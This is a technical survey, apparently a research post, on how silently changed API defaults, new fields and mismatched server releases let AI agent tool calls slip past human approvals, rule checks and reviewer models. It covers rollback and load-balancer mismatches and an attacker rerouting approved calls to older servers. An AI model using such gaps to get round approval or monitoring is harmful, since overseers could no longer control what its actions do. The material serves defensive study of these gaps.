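### How often models leave fields out

The example's 950 omissions are invented, so it matters how often models actually omit optional fields. Pan argues that models fill in the fields plainly needed for the task and leave out nearly everything else, which would make the default the most common value of any optional field. This is plausible, but Pan offers no measurements.

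Li and colleagues measured something close to it. They gave models a search tool with 20 fields and tasks that needed three of them. Over 751 calls, the models filled in 5.4 fields on average and never more than 17, so the average call left almost 15 to the service. The models differed widely. Two of them filled in a field whose value they couldn't know, such as the marker for a page of results, in every call, while five others never did. A company that switches models could therefore see a very different catch rate from the same rule and the same changed default.

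When the researchers reduced the tool to the three relevant fields, the models filled in exactly those three. They recommend that developers expose fewer fields, since models make mistakes in fields they don't need. They don't discuss a drawback of this advice. If a developer hides `notify` from the model, the underlying code chooses its value on every call, and a rule that checks the arguments has no `notify` field to test.

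Tools for software developers often have many fields that a model can omit. *Agent Seer* (2026), a study of automatically generated tool-use scenarios, found that tools for Git had 11.2 fields on average, 95 percent of them optional. For the Redis database, the study's system often omitted an optional expiry time even when the scenario implied that the data should be temporary. If Redis keeps data indefinitely when the expiry time is omitted, a password reset code meant to last ten minutes stays in storage until something removes it.

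An omission can also change a result without causing an error. *BioTool* (2026), a dataset of calls to biology databases, describes a request for comparative gene data in which the model left out the species. The service returned data for the wrong organism.

These counts come mostly from searches and benchmark tasks, and none measures how often agents omit the fields that notify people, spend money or make data public. A model may be more careful with those fields, but the 20 percent result above suggests that an agent that set `notify` in four calls out of five would still lose most of the rule's protection.

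### Tests that preserve the old default

Tests often can't reveal even a drop from 100 percent to 5 percent, because developers rarely test agents against the real service. A test that moved 1,000 real meetings would be slow and could email real guests, so developers use a mock server, a small program that imitates the service, or replay replies they recorded earlier.

Suppose a developer writes a mock calendar in January, when `notify` defaults to false. The mock counts a notification only if the call sets `notify` to true. Each night the test sends the 1,000 updates to the mock, which counts 50 notifications. The rule catches all 50, so the test reports a catch rate of 100 percent. In June the calendar service changes the default to true. The mock still runs January's code, so the test still reports 100 percent, but the rule's real catch rate is now 5 percent.

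Recorded replies preserve the old default even more reliably. The replay software returns the reply it stored for each request, and because the agent's calls haven't changed, each one matches a reply from before June. If the calls had changed, the software would find no match and the test would fail, which would at least make somebody look.

Academic benchmarks have moved in the same direction, for good reasons. Li and colleagues report that one benchmark's live services were unstable, so later researchers added stored replies and a language model to imitate the services. Many of the same researchers then trained a simulator on exchanges with more than 7,000 real APIs. A simulator bases its replies on documentation or past behaviour, so a benchmark that relies on one "reports a robustness it has not tested".

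A test that runs the real tool server can detect changes only in the parts of the system it actually runs. Kim and Kang's test of GitHub's server, for example, used a stand-in for GitHub's web service, so it would have shown no difference if GitHub had changed the default there instead.

### A study that holds the tools' meaning fixed

A study can also hold meanings fixed on purpose. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested how well models cope with interface drift, which they define as changes to the text describing a tool that leave its behaviour unchanged. They added outdated examples to descriptions, renamed fields and included distracting tools with similar descriptions. They then compared each call with a reference answer, translated into the new field names where necessary.

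On 200 tasks from a public benchmark, a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 58.0 percent of the calls right under drift. The researchers then added a repair step in which a program checks the call against the schema, and if it finds an error, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again. This raised the score to 80.5 percent. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 71.7 to 81.3 percent. In a separate comparison on that benchmark, the distracting tools caused most of the damage, while outdated descriptions and renamed fields did little harm.

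The repair step works because the failures in this study are visible. The schema check flagged 65 of the 67 calls that drift had spoiled across the two benchmarks. If the calendar's default flips silently, the model writes the same correct call as before, the check finds no error, and the repair step never runs. The call matches the reference answer and gets full marks, even though it emails the guests. The scores therefore measure whether a model can still write the intended call, but not what the call causes.

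Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined 11 entries in the changelogs of Stripe and the note-taking service Notion to test whether the changes in their study were realistic. Nine resembled the kinds of drift they had studied, and two were larger redesigns. They cite an entry about checkout page parameters from Stripe's version 2022-08-01. The same version also stopped adding pending charges to invoices by default, a change that their method would score as harmless.

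### Whether a reviewer who judges purpose would notice

A second model that reviews calls can compare each call with the reason for it, which a fixed rule can't do. Suppose a user writes "move the redundancy meeting to 3 pm, and don't tell the team yet". A rule that checks the `notify` field passes a call that omits it. A reviewing model that has read the request could flag that the call doesn't specify whether the team will be notified. On this view, the failures above come from crude rules, and a reviewer with good judgement would avoid them.

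To judge a call that omits a field, a reviewer needs to know what omitting it does today, but the reviewer usually has the same information as the agent. Fox (2026), in *Do stricter MCP tool schemas increase agent reliability?*, notes that an agent writes its calls from a tool's name, description and fields, and knows nothing about the tool's code. GitHub's old schema didn't explain what omitting `private` did, so a reviewer would have had to guess. Such gaps are common. Li and colleagues found that 29.4 percent of the 721,320 parameters they examined in public API descriptions had no description.

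A reviewer can do well when the schema is current and complete. For example, a reviewer that reads GitHub's newer documentation can tell that a call that gives only a name should create a private repository, though it would be wrong if the call reached an older server. Knowledge from training can be worse than none, because years of examples in which an update sent no emails would give a model reason to approve the update confidently. When the schema stays the same, as it did when DBHub's read-only mode changed, even a perfect reading of the current documents gives no warning.

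If the reviewer also read the service's reply, it would have more information, but only after the action had taken effect. The evidence suggests that models use such clues poorly. In 94 runs where a service interpreted a search incorrectly and returned nothing, the models Li and colleagues tested tried a different value in only 11, and none of those attempts found the missing data. Those models were trying to finish a task rather than looking for faults, so a dedicated reviewer might do better.

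A reviewer who doesn't know the default can also help by recognising when it matters. The purpose of the redundancy meeting determines whether guests should be notified, so the reviewer can insist on an explicit value. This applies the stricter rule only where the purpose calls for it. If 100 of the 950 omissions concerned sensitive meetings, the reviewer would question those 100. A person would then see 150 cases instead of 1,000, including the 50 updates that request notifications. The other 850 updates would still notify guests after the default changed, because nothing in the users' requests indicated that notifications mattered.

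New fields are harder for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer can ask about `notify` because informing the guests is a familiar part of moving a meeting, but it has no reason to ask whether moving the meeting will make the company pay for a second room.

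## Calls written under one version and run under another

If the API version changes after a person approves a call, the call can do something that person didn't intend. Suppose an agent reads the schema of GitHub's version 1.4.0, in which omitting `private` creates a private repository, and writes a call that contains only the name `project-x`. A manager who knows that default approves the call. If the operator goes back to version 1.3.0 before the call runs, it creates a public repository, even though nobody misread the schema or changed the arguments.

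Kim and Kang call this schema-epoch drift. A schema epoch is a schema together with the handler behind it and the parts of the context that affect security, such as the server's configuration. Drift occurs when a call written in one epoch runs in another that gives the same arguments a different security effect. In the notation of the first section, the manager approved

***h*<sub>1</sub>(*a* completed by *d*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>)**

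and the service carried out

***h*<sub>2</sub>(*a* completed by *d*<sub>2</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>)**

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a related problem in which an agent checks something with one call and acts on it with another, and the world changes in between. Schema-epoch drift needs only one call, because the code that interprets the call can change even when the world stays the same.

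Ordinary maintenance can cause the drift, and so can an attacker who controls how a company routes its requests. The attacker can shut down the newer servers while a call waits for approval, which sends the call to an older server without changing the call, the model or the approval.

### How long a call can wait

Some agent products let a call wait a long time for approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to building agents on its platform, lists "months or years" as the typical wait for one kind of approval. OpenAI's *人机协作*, the Chinese edition of its guide to human approval, explains how to save a paused agent in a database and resume it later.

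For long waits, OpenAI suggests that developers store a version number with the paused agent and resume the agent on the matching version of their own code. Temporal, whose software keeps long tasks running through crashes, can do this more automatically. Its *Worker Versioning* describes how to keep each task on the release where it started, and its examples include AI agents that run for weeks. Both methods protect the agent's own code, but neither controls which release of GitHub's server receives the agent's call.

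A call can also be out of date as soon as the model writes it. MCP's current rules let a server state how long a client may reuse a list of tools. Model Context Protocol gives an example of 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. With that limit, a model may write its call from a list that is almost five minutes old, unless a notice of a change arrives first.

Some agent software doesn't guarantee that the approved arguments are the ones that run. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that three of the eight products it could measure tied an approval to the exact call, one did so partly, and four did not. Tying the approval to the arguments wouldn't help with `project-x`, because its arguments never change.

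### Twelve held calls

Kim and Kang tested whether a real agent product would run a call written before a tool was updated after the update. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex, to an invented tool with an optional recipient. A call without a recipient went to a local program labelled SAFE in version 1 of the tool and to another, labelled PROTECTED, in version 2.

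The model read version 1's schema and wrote an empty call, `{}`. While Codex waited for permission, the server moved to version 2 and sent a notice that its tool list had changed. Codex kept the arguments and sent them once it had permission. Across four patterns of update, all 12 held calls reached PROTECTED. In six control runs, where the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, the calls reached SAFE. In two more controls, a strict rule stopped the call before it had any effect.

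The notice made no difference because it is meant to make the client fetch a new list, which helps with the next call but doesn't change a call already written. Some clients may not even fetch the list. *MCP*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes Cursor and Claude Code ignoring such notices mid-session.

The researchers timed the updates themselves, so the 12 out of 12 result doesn't measure how often a real update arrives after a call is written but before it runs. It shows that the new default can take effect even when the model, the permission step and the notice all work as designed.

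### Old and new servers side by side

Operators usually replace a group of servers a few at a time, so for a while both releases answer requests. Kim and Kang reproduced this with two servers running GitHub's old release and two running the new one. They put the servers behind HAProxy, a load balancer, which distributed requests among them without reading the contents. Whenever the schema came from a new server and the call went to an old one, the result was a request for a public repository.

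A simple model gives the size of the risk. If a share *s* of the servers run the new release and each request goes to a server at random, the chance of a new schema followed by an old handler is

***s*(1 − *s*)**

The chance of this mismatch is 25 percent when half the servers have the new release and 9 percent when nine out of ten do. The opposite mismatch is equally likely, but with this default it only makes a repository private when the caller might have wanted it public. A call that sets `private` explicitly avoids both problems.

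Sticky routing, which keeps each client on one server, eliminated the mismatch but has since become harder to arrange. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July revision drops the session identifier from requests, so that any server in a group can answer any of them. This makes large services easier to run, but an operator who wants to keep a client on one server now needs another way to recognise it, such as its network address.

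Model Context Protocol now advises servers to return an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, that the model sends back as an argument. This is meant to prevent mix-ups between sessions, like the one in OpenClaw, but the identifier doesn't specify which release should interpret the call.

### A rollback behind an unchanged address

Sticky routing can't help if no server with the right release remains. Kim and Kang set up this case with ContextForge, an IBM gateway that stores its own copy of a server's tool list. Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers, ran four copies of GitHub's server behind the gateway at a single address.

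The model used the stored schema from version 1.4 to write a call that specified only a name. Before the researchers released the call, Kubernetes replaced all four servers with version 1.3, using its default update procedure. Every held call then requested a public repository, while calls in the control runs, which had no rollback, requested private ones. The tool's name and address did not change, and the schema the model had used still gave private as the default.

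Careful instructions don't ensure that a call runs on the right release either. In Kim and Kang's prompt test, nine of the 16 completed calls ran on a different release, though with safe values written out. Rereading the schema didn't help. In eight trials, it never led the model to request the tool list again, presumably because the model reread the copy it already had.

### Tying the call to a release

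Kim and Kang's remedy is called formation-consistent dispatch, where "formation" means the writing of the call. Its rule is that a call may run only on a release that the call's record already permitted when the model wrote it. Software in the host and in a gateway enforces the rule in these steps:

1. When the host fetches the tool list, the gateway supplies a signed credential for each tool, which identifies the exact schema and the program behind it. The host keeps the credentials and gives the model only the ordinary schema.
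2. When the model writes a call, the host stores it with the matching credential and an effect contract, a statement of the most that this call is allowed to do.
3. If the operator has a replacement release ready, the software uses an analysis of its source code to predict what it would do with this call. If the prediction fits the contract, the host records the replacement as the call's successor.
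4. When the call is ready to run, the gateway sends it to the original release if that release is still available.
5. If the operator has fully retired the original, the gateway may use the recorded successor. Without one, it rejects the call, and the agent has to write a new call and get any required approval again.
6. Just before the effect, a final guard can check that the program about to act is the one the gateway chose.

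The list of permitted releases can become shorter while the call waits, because someone may revoke a successor, but it can never become longer. If *A*(*t*) is the set of releases that may run the call at time *t*, and the model writes the call at time 0, then for any later times *t*<sub>1</sub> < *t*<sub>2</sub>

***A*(*t*<sub>2</sub>) ⊆ *A*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ⊆ *A*(0)**

Step 5 requires full retirement because a server that has stopped answering may already have done the work. If a payment server charges a card and then loses its connection, a gateway that switches to the successor could charge the card again. Kim and Kang compared their system, formation-consistent dispatch, with a simpler one that switched whenever the route to the original disappeared. With a call still active on the original, the simpler system ran the successor in all 20 trials, while formation-consistent dispatch refused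 to in all 20.

### The containment condition for `project-x`

The comparison in step 3 depends on this condition:

**actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ effect contract**

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If both parts hold, the successor can't do anything with this call that the contract forbids, at least among the kinds of effect the analysis covers. The software checks only the right-hand part. The left-hand part, that the prediction leaves nothing out, depends on human review of the analysis.

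For the call that contains only the name `project-x`, the contract allows creating a GitHub repository with that name and visibility no wider than private. To predict the call's effect, the software uses an effect profile, which is a set of instructions, written and reviewed by people, for analysing one tool. Following GitHub's profile, the software finds the `CreateRepository` code, locates the line that reads the value of `private`, notes the default and traces the value into the request that the server sends.

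| Release | Arguments | Predicted visibility | Within the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.0 | Name only | Private, because the default is true | Yes |
| 1.3.0 | Name only | Public, because the default is false | No |
| Either | Name and `private: true` | Private | Yes |

A prediction that is too broad only stops a safe call. For example, if the profile doesn't supply the default, the software treats the effect as unknown and records no successor. A prediction that is too narrow is more dangerous because it can let an unsafe call through. Suppose a new release also posted each repository's name to a public chat channel, and the profile omitted this effect. The call would then break the contract even though its predicted effects complied.

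To reduce this risk, the researchers added a guard that lists the functions called in the reviewed part of the code and rejects a release that calls an unfamiliar one. The guard rejected all 12 new calls they inserted that dealt with files, networks or other programs, and accepted four edits that changed only comments. But it compares names, so it misses changes in how a familiar function elsewhere in the program behaves.

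The contract can also be wrong. A host can take `private` from version 1.4.0's schema and use it as the limit. Version 1.3.0's schema gave no default, so a host using that schema would have to get the limit from the user's request or a company policy.

The study's effect records cover the operation, the account, the destination, the resource, how exposed it is and what the call may write. They have no entry for an amount of money. A profile's author could perhaps treat an email to forty guests as forty destinations, but none of the four profiles deals with notifications or payments.

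### Four policies for six waiting calls

Kim and Kang then compared their method with three simpler policies. The model wrote two kinds of call under version 1.4.0, one with `private: true` and one with only a name, and both kinds received approval. After retiring version 1.4.0, the researchers let each policy decide whether the calls could run on version 1.3.0. They tested each kind three times:

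| Policy | Calls with `private: true` completed | Name-only calls completed | Calls that need new approval | Requests for public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning: only the original release may run a call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reject every call for the other release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Accept every call for the other release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

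Exact pinning was as safe as formation-consistent dispatch, so the benefit of formation-consistent dispatch, the more elaborate method, was that it saved three approvals. Because the outcomes follow from the rules, more repetitions would probably have given the same pattern. The savings in practice depend on the share of waiting calls that are safe on the other release, which the experiment fixed at half.

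Suppose an operator has 200 calls waiting, 150 of them safe to run on the replacement, and each new approval takes 20 seconds. Approving all 200 again under exact pinning would take about 67 minutes, while approving only the other 50 under formation-consistent dispatch would take about 17. For a small company, saving 50 minutes would hardly justify writing and reviewing an effect profile. The work is easier to justify for a large operator that changes releases every week, or when people must reconstruct a long task before approving it again.

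Only the calls where the model had written the value remained valid. When an agent sets important fields explicitly, a change of release therefore also invalidates fewer approvals.

### Successors that arrive too late

Formation-consistent dispatch sometimes rejects calls that would have been harmless. In another experiment, Kim and Kang replaced version 1.4.0 with version 1.5.0, which also creates private repositories by default. If the host had already recorded 1.5.0 as the successor when the model wrote the call, the call ran on 1.5.0 in all five trials. If a reviewer certified 1.5.0 only afterward, the system rejected the call in all five. When certificates were generated from source code, a call written before the certificate was issued failed in all three trials, while a newly written call succeeded in all three.

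Kim and Kang defend this strictness by arguing that an approval may cover more than effects. A hospital's security team might approve particular releases because the program will handle patients' login details. A new release would then add a program that the team never considered, even if the release fit the effect contract.

This is a good reason where people do approve releases, but many approvals don't work that way. A manager who sees only "create repository: project-x" has no opinion about version 1.5.0 and probably cares only that the repository stays private. A rule that accepts any release within the contract is closer to what that manager meant to approve. Kim and Kang accept that an operator may choose such a rule, but treat it as a different and broader permission.

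The strict rule causes the most trouble in an emergency. If the operator has to replace a server at once because of a security flaw, the waiting calls may have been written before the fixed release existed, in which case they all need new approval. The prototype also records only one successor, so a call that permits version 2 as a replacement for version 1 can't move on to version 3. At the Azure server's 2025 pace of two releases a week, both permitted releases could be replaced while a call waits two weeks to run. The operator can prevent this by hiding the old release from new callers and keeping it running for waiting calls, but that means maintaining old software for longer.

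### Thirty-two releases

Kim and Kang tested whether a profile written for a few releases would work on others. They wrote profiles for GitHub's server, the Azure server, Reference Git and DBHub, and applied each to eight releases. The profiles handled 29 of the 32 releases automatically. The software passed the other three, the DBHub releases with reorganised code, to a person for review.

The evidence is strongest for GitHub and Azure. The researchers built each profile from two releases and froze it before examining the source code of eight other releases. All 16 results matched those of a separate program written to check them. For Reference Git and DBHub, the 13 automatic results matched what the real servers did.

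Many of the 29 successes repeat the analysis of nearly identical code, because the researchers chose releases around known changes and each product's releases fell into two groups, with the same relevant behaviour within each group. The three failures came from a routine reorganisation of a program.

Each profile also covers very little. GitHub's covers one tool, while a separate test in the same study used 19 GitHub tools. DBHub's can classify a single query that reads data and a few commands that read or change a database setting, and it treats anything else as unknown. An agent that sends two database commands in one call therefore gets no automatic successor, even if the new release would treat them exactly as the old one did.

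The method relies on the people who write the profiles and on a trusted registrar. The registrar declares which program, settings and outside services make up each release, and vouches that the running program was built from the analyzed source code. If the registrar leaves out a feature flag that controls notifications, someone can flip the flag while a call waits, and every check still passes. The signed declaration makes such an omission easier for an auditor to find, but only if the auditor knows the flag exists.

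### The added delay

On one computer, tying a call to its release added about 0.03 milliseconds, and the final guard added a median of 0.32 milliseconds. On three virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, the median delay was 10.42 milliseconds when calls ran one at a time. With 32 calls running at once, the system completed calls at 62.7 percent of the rate of an unprotected system.

An extra ten milliseconds matters little for a call that has already waited an hour for a manager. The lower rate matters more to a company whose agents make thousands of unattended calls. To keep up, it would need about 1.6 times as many machines, if capacity grows in proportion to their number. The gateway also blocks all calls when the shared registry of releases is unavailable.

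The models chose tools about as well with the system as without it, since their input never included the extra information. Over 100 prompts, GPT produced 64 acceptable calls with the system and 63 without it. The count differed by one call for a second model and was the same for a third.

### Services with private source code

Customers of Stripe or Meta can't apply formation-consistent dispatch to those companies' services. Customers don't have the source code they would need to predict a call's effects, can't reliably identify which release will run, and can't put a guard immediately before the charge is made or the ad is published.

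Even with GitHub's open-source server, the analysis ends at the request to GitHub's web service, which is closed-source. That is enough for `private`, because the server writes that value into the request. But the analysis would miss a change in how the web service treats a field that the server leaves out. Kim and Kang therefore require the operator to record a fixed revision of every service behind the tool, or a contract that the service itself enforces. Stripe's dated API versions might serve as such revisions. Meta's version numbers would not be enough, since its new default for videos seems to have reached versions already in use.

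Methods that need no source code can check only what the service publishes. In a test by Ameur and colleagues, behaviour changed while the schema stayed identical, and none of the rules they tested caught the change, including one that accepts only the exact definition the user approved. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) checks each call against an approved version of a service's published description. In 45 artificial cases, it flagged all 35 unsafe calls and none of the 10 safe ones. Gupta excludes services that change their behaviour while the description stays the same, which is how a silent change at a closed service would usually look.

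The provider is better placed to solve the problem because it has the source code and controls the rollout. It could attach a release identifier to the tool list, let callers send it back with each call, and refuse any call whose meaning has changed since that release. Customers would have to trust the provider to decide which changes count as changes in meaning, much as operators trust the registrar in Kim and Kang.

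If a service reveals its version, a customer can use a simpler rule. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coding agents, treats an approval as a receipt that is valid for one use and one version. This rule needs no profiles, but it also stops harmless calls. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, describe the same weakness in checks on data. A new audit note and a failed safety test both change a record's version number, so a system can only tell them apart by checking the relevant facts. The rule also fails if behaviour changes while the version number stays the same, as probably happened with Meta's video default.

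## Checks that could catch the change

Customers who can't see a service's source code can still use several simpler checks. Checking before a call can prevent its effect but requires predicting it, while checking afterwards can show the actual effect, but perhaps too late to stop it.

### Values that the caller fills in

The cheapest precaution is to write every consequential value into the call. An agent moving a meeting would then send:

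```
move_event
{ "event_id": "ev_42", "start": "15:00", "time_zone": "Europe/Berlin",
  "scope": "this_event", "notify_guests": false }
```

Telling the model to do this isn't reliable, because models leave out most optional fields. The host can do it instead. It keeps a small table of values for each tool, *k*, and copies them into any field the model left empty. The formula becomes

**effect = *h*(*a* completed by *k*, then by *d*, *c*)**

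and a new default in *d* can't affect any field that *k* covers. The host should do this before the call reaches a rule or an approval screen, so that a rule that requires an explicit `notify` value finds one in every update.

Somebody still has to choose the defaults in the table. If no value suits every user, the host can leave that field out of the table and return an error when a call from the model omits it. The model then has to choose a value or ask the user.

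Explicit values protect against changed defaults but not against new fields or changes in what existing fields mean. They also have no effect when the handler ignores the field, as the older Azure releases did with the network option. A developer can test for this by sending the call twice to disposable objects, once with each value, and checking that the results differ. The test takes two calls per field, and the developer has to repeat it after every upgrade or rollback.

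### A closed list of reviewed fields

To guard against new fields, the host can store the name of every field that a person has reviewed. Whenever it fetches the tool list, it suspends any tool that has a field whose name isn't in the store. If `rebook_room` appeared in the schema of `move_event`, the agent could not move another meeting until a person had reviewed the new field. The reviewer would probably add `rebook_room: false` to the host's table, and calls could then resume.

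Ameur and colleagues tested whether software could tell from a field's name that it needs review, using fields from real MCP servers. Two of them separately labelled 176 cases by whether the field could redirect an action, send data somewhere, change whose account the call used or change how the action ran, and a third settled their disagreements. A program that matched patterns in names was wrong about a quarter of the fields it flagged and missed at least 40 percent of those that mattered, including `saveScript` and `webhook.headers`. The researchers' own rule therefore treats every unreviewed field as consequential.

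The list also has to record whether a tool accepts undeclared fields. A server can start accepting any field in one release and give a particular field a meaning in the next. No new name appears in the first release, even though callers can already send the field. In the study, 129 of the 580 schema changes that kept old calls valid made part of a schema accept undeclared fields.

Reviews take time, and some are repetitive. One server for controlling mobile phones added the same two file-path fields to 37 tools, which would produce 37 separate suspensions unless the host grouped them.

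A closed list covers only the schema the host receives. Suppose the calendar company adds `rebook_room` to its web API, but the tool server between that API and the agent doesn't expose the field. The host finds nothing new, and the company using the agent still pays for a second room. To prevent this, the tool server's developer would have to keep a second list for the calendar company's API.

### Fixed versions

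Version pinning can protect against all three kinds of change if the company runs the tool server itself, because the same program with the same settings has the same defaults, fields and handler. The pin has to identify the exact program. In Docker, that means pinning to a digest, a fingerprint computed from the program's contents, because a label such as `latest` can later refer to a different program.

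Pinning a version of someone else's web service protects callers only to the extent that the provider keeps old versions unchanged. Stripe kept the old invoice default for callers on old versions, but Meta seems to have applied its new video default to versions already in use. *ProbeID* (2026) recorded the replies to a set of test calls on 16 MCP servers, then repeated the calls at intervals. In ten rounds from day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave replies that no longer matched the original ones, although every server still had the version number recorded at the start. The causes may lie in services or data behind the servers, which a server's version number doesn't cover.

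The public MCP registry can't reveal a change in a tool's behaviour because it keeps no versions of tool definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the registry. Among servers with more than one registered version, 40.6 percent had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. In 4.2 percent of cases, the entry now directed callers to another host, and the registry had no way to notify people who had already installed the server. The census recommends that clients request consent again after a change of host.

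Pinning also keeps old flaws. A company that stayed on Reference Git's release 2025.11.25 would have kept the security hole that the next release fixed. Most pins on web services also expire, and a company that has skipped two years of versions then has to review all the changes at once.

### How comparison tools rate a new default

Before an upgrade, a program can compare the old and new schemas. A changed default stops the upgrade only if the program rates the change as severe enough.

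Buf's *Rules and categories* describes the strictest check. Buf checks Protocol Buffers definitions at four levels of strictness and treats a changed default as breaking at all four, because programs using the old and new definitions would interpret the same data differently. The rule works only with version 2 of Buf's configuration file, so a team with an older file gets no warning.

In proto3, a common version of the Protocol Buffers language, the rule has little to check because every field's default is the zero value for its type. If developers want an omitted `notify_guests` to mean "yes", they have to put that logic in the handler, where Buf can't detect it.

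Buf's two stricter levels flag a field that gains explicit presence, which records whether the caller set the field. The two more lenient levels, including the one Buf recommends as a minimum, accept the change. A team using that recommended level would get no warning before the zeros an agent sends as filler began to change people's reminders.

For ordinary web APIs, oasdiff compares OpenAPI descriptions. According to pkg.go.dev's *checker* (2026), the reference page for its code, oasdiff reports added, changed and removed defaults as separate findings, and also reports new optional fields. A team still has to check which of these findings will block a release. erraggy's *breaking changes*, the guide to a similar tool, rates a new required field as an error but calls for only a minor version increase when a default changes.

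Unlike JSON Schema, the API query language GraphQL requires the server to fill in a declared default when the caller omits the argument, so the published default is the one the server uses. GraphQL's main JavaScript library classifies changed defaults and new optional arguments as "dangerous", its category for changes that leave old queries valid but may alter their results.

| Comparison tool | Changed default | New optional field |
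|---|---|---|
| Buf | Breaking at every level | No rule against it |
| oasdiff | Has its own finding | Has its own finding |
| erraggy's tool | Minor version increase | Not breaking |
| GraphQL's JavaScript library | Dangerous | Dangerous |

Many teams stop a release only for breaking changes, so a default change marked "dangerous" goes out with a note in a log. Some review software also reports fewer findings to avoid tiring its users. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that can run oasdiff, offers a quieter profile that reports only the breaking changes it is more confident about. It also skips oasdiff when a code change leaves the API description untouched, so a developer who changes a default only in the handler would get no comparison.

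Chen and colleagues reviewed 43 detection methods and found a similar limit. The methods were highly accurate for changes to a library's visible interface but covered only some changes in behaviour.

### Fingerprints of tool definitions

A host can also detect changes without rating them. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the tool's definition. It computes the hash again each time it fetches the tool list, and if even one character has changed, the hashes differ. ETDI, a security extension for MCP that Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds signatures that show who published a definition. Kim and Kang note that ETDI stores the approved version and hash, and requires new approval if the definition changes.

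A hash can detect changes only in the text it covers. The security scanner mcp-scan hashed only a tool's description, so it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues widened a tool's schema without changing its description. Its makers have since removed the check. A hash of the whole definition would have caught GitHub's new repository default, because the developers changed the published schema along with the handler.

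The cost is the number of approvals. Ameur and colleagues counted how many each rule would have required across 39 servers over 21 months, leaving out newly added tools:

| When the host asks for a new approval | Approvals | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | 95 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 57 |
| The schema allows something new, or the software can't tell | 645 | 31 |
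| The schema makes an old call invalid | 617 | 29 |

Few people use all 39 servers. But the sample included at most 20 releases of each, so someone who installed every update could have faced more requests per server. Even with 31 requests a month, users may start to approve them without reading, as the researchers acknowledge.

Hashing the full definition produced 807 requests for changes to titles and descriptions alone. Ignoring those changes saves a lot of work, but it can let a change in behavior go unnoticed. If a developer rewords a description in the same release that changes the handler, a full hash gives somebody a reason to look, while a rule that covers only the schema lets the tool continue. If the definition stays identical, as it did when DBHub changed its read-only mode, no hash of it can detect the change.

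### Recording what a release does

A developer can find behavioural changes by running both releases and comparing the results, but ordinary tests often miss them. Hejderup and Gousios, cited by Monce and colleagues, planted faults in the libraries that 262 Java projects used. The projects' own tests caught 47 percent of the faults in libraries they used directly and 35 percent of those in libraries they used indirectly.

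*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) describes Gilesi, a program that gets more information from the same tests. Gilesi runs a project's tests and records a snapshot of each exchange between the project and a library, including the method, the inputs and the result. After an upgrade, it runs the tests again and compares the new snapshots with the old ones.

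In one of their examples, a project opens a GitHub issue for each error and uses a library to describe the error. The researchers changed the library to return nothing. The project's test still passed because it checked only the beginning of the issue's text. The snapshots differed because the same error produced a description before the change and an empty result after it.

Monce and colleagues planted 158 such faults across two libraries and 27 projects that use them. Existing tests caught 141, and snapshots caught those and 10 more. The faults were crude, because each replaced a whole method with a line that returned an empty or zero value. A flipped default would be subtler. The researchers expect snapshots to have a larger advantage over existing tests on subtler faults, but they haven't tested this.

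Though few, the seven misses are worrying for agents because in some, the fault removed a side effect, such as writing output, without changing the value returned. Similarly, an update that now emails forty guests but still returns "Event moved" would produce the same snapshot as before. In the other misses, the altered method behaved as it had before the change.

A developer can reduce this problem by also recording between the tool server and the remote service, as Kim and Kang did with the GitHub and Azure tool servers. This catches a new default in the tool server before any agent uses the release, but it doesn't catch a new default in the remote service.

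Replaying calls against the live service, as in *ProbeID*, covers the missing part but causes false alarms. On day 69, a tool that lists accessible folders gave a new answer because someone had renamed a folder on the computer running the test. Two other tools appeared to change because of the test software, so the test counted ten changed tools when only seven had drifted. In a separate test on 16 tasks, a verifier built on such replays cut the number of wrong values reaching the agent from 93 to 20. It also refused 102 calls, though none in the runs without tampering. Live replays are practical only for calls that are harmless to repeat, which rules out most payments and deletions.

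### Stale instructions and false alarms

An agent's written instructions can also go out of date. Developers often give agents skills, reusable documents that explain how to do a job such as deploying a website. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a test built from 49 skills. Each of its 880 cases pairs a skill document with a set of circumstances. In 281 cases, something the skill relies on has changed, and 107 of those changes come from real package registries and changelogs. The other 599 cases are controls, many of which contain a change that doesn't matter, such as a new version number in a comment.

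Their monitor, SkillGuard, first identifies the details a skill depends on and then checks only those. It caught between 24 and 76 percent of the changes, depending on which of five language models it used. It raised no false alarms in the 599 controls, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. A simpler monitor that checked every address and version it found caught 30 percent of the changes and had a false-alarm rate of 40 percent.

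The 76 percent overstates how well SkillGuard would find a silent change, because the researchers supplied the old and new values in that test. Without those values, SkillGuard had to look for evidence in registries and web addresses, and it found 12 of the 22 stale skills. It also flagged two others that the researchers first counted as false alarms but later judged stale. It caught every changed address and version number, but only six of nine configuration changes and three of five schema changes, the two kinds that matter most here. These samples are small.

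Fan and colleagues also simulated canary runs, which carry out a skill's steps in a working copy of its environment. These runs caught every change with no false alarms, but the researchers treat this as an upper limit because they assumed that everything the skill touches is available to run. A canary run for an agent that bills customers, for example, would need a payment service that behaves exactly like the real one.

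### Dry runs

A dry run can check the service's current behaviour at the moment the agent needs it. The most useful kind returns the completed request:

```
move_event, dry run: nothing has changed yet
{ "event_id": "ev_42", "start": "15:00",
  "notify_guests": true, "rebook_room": true }
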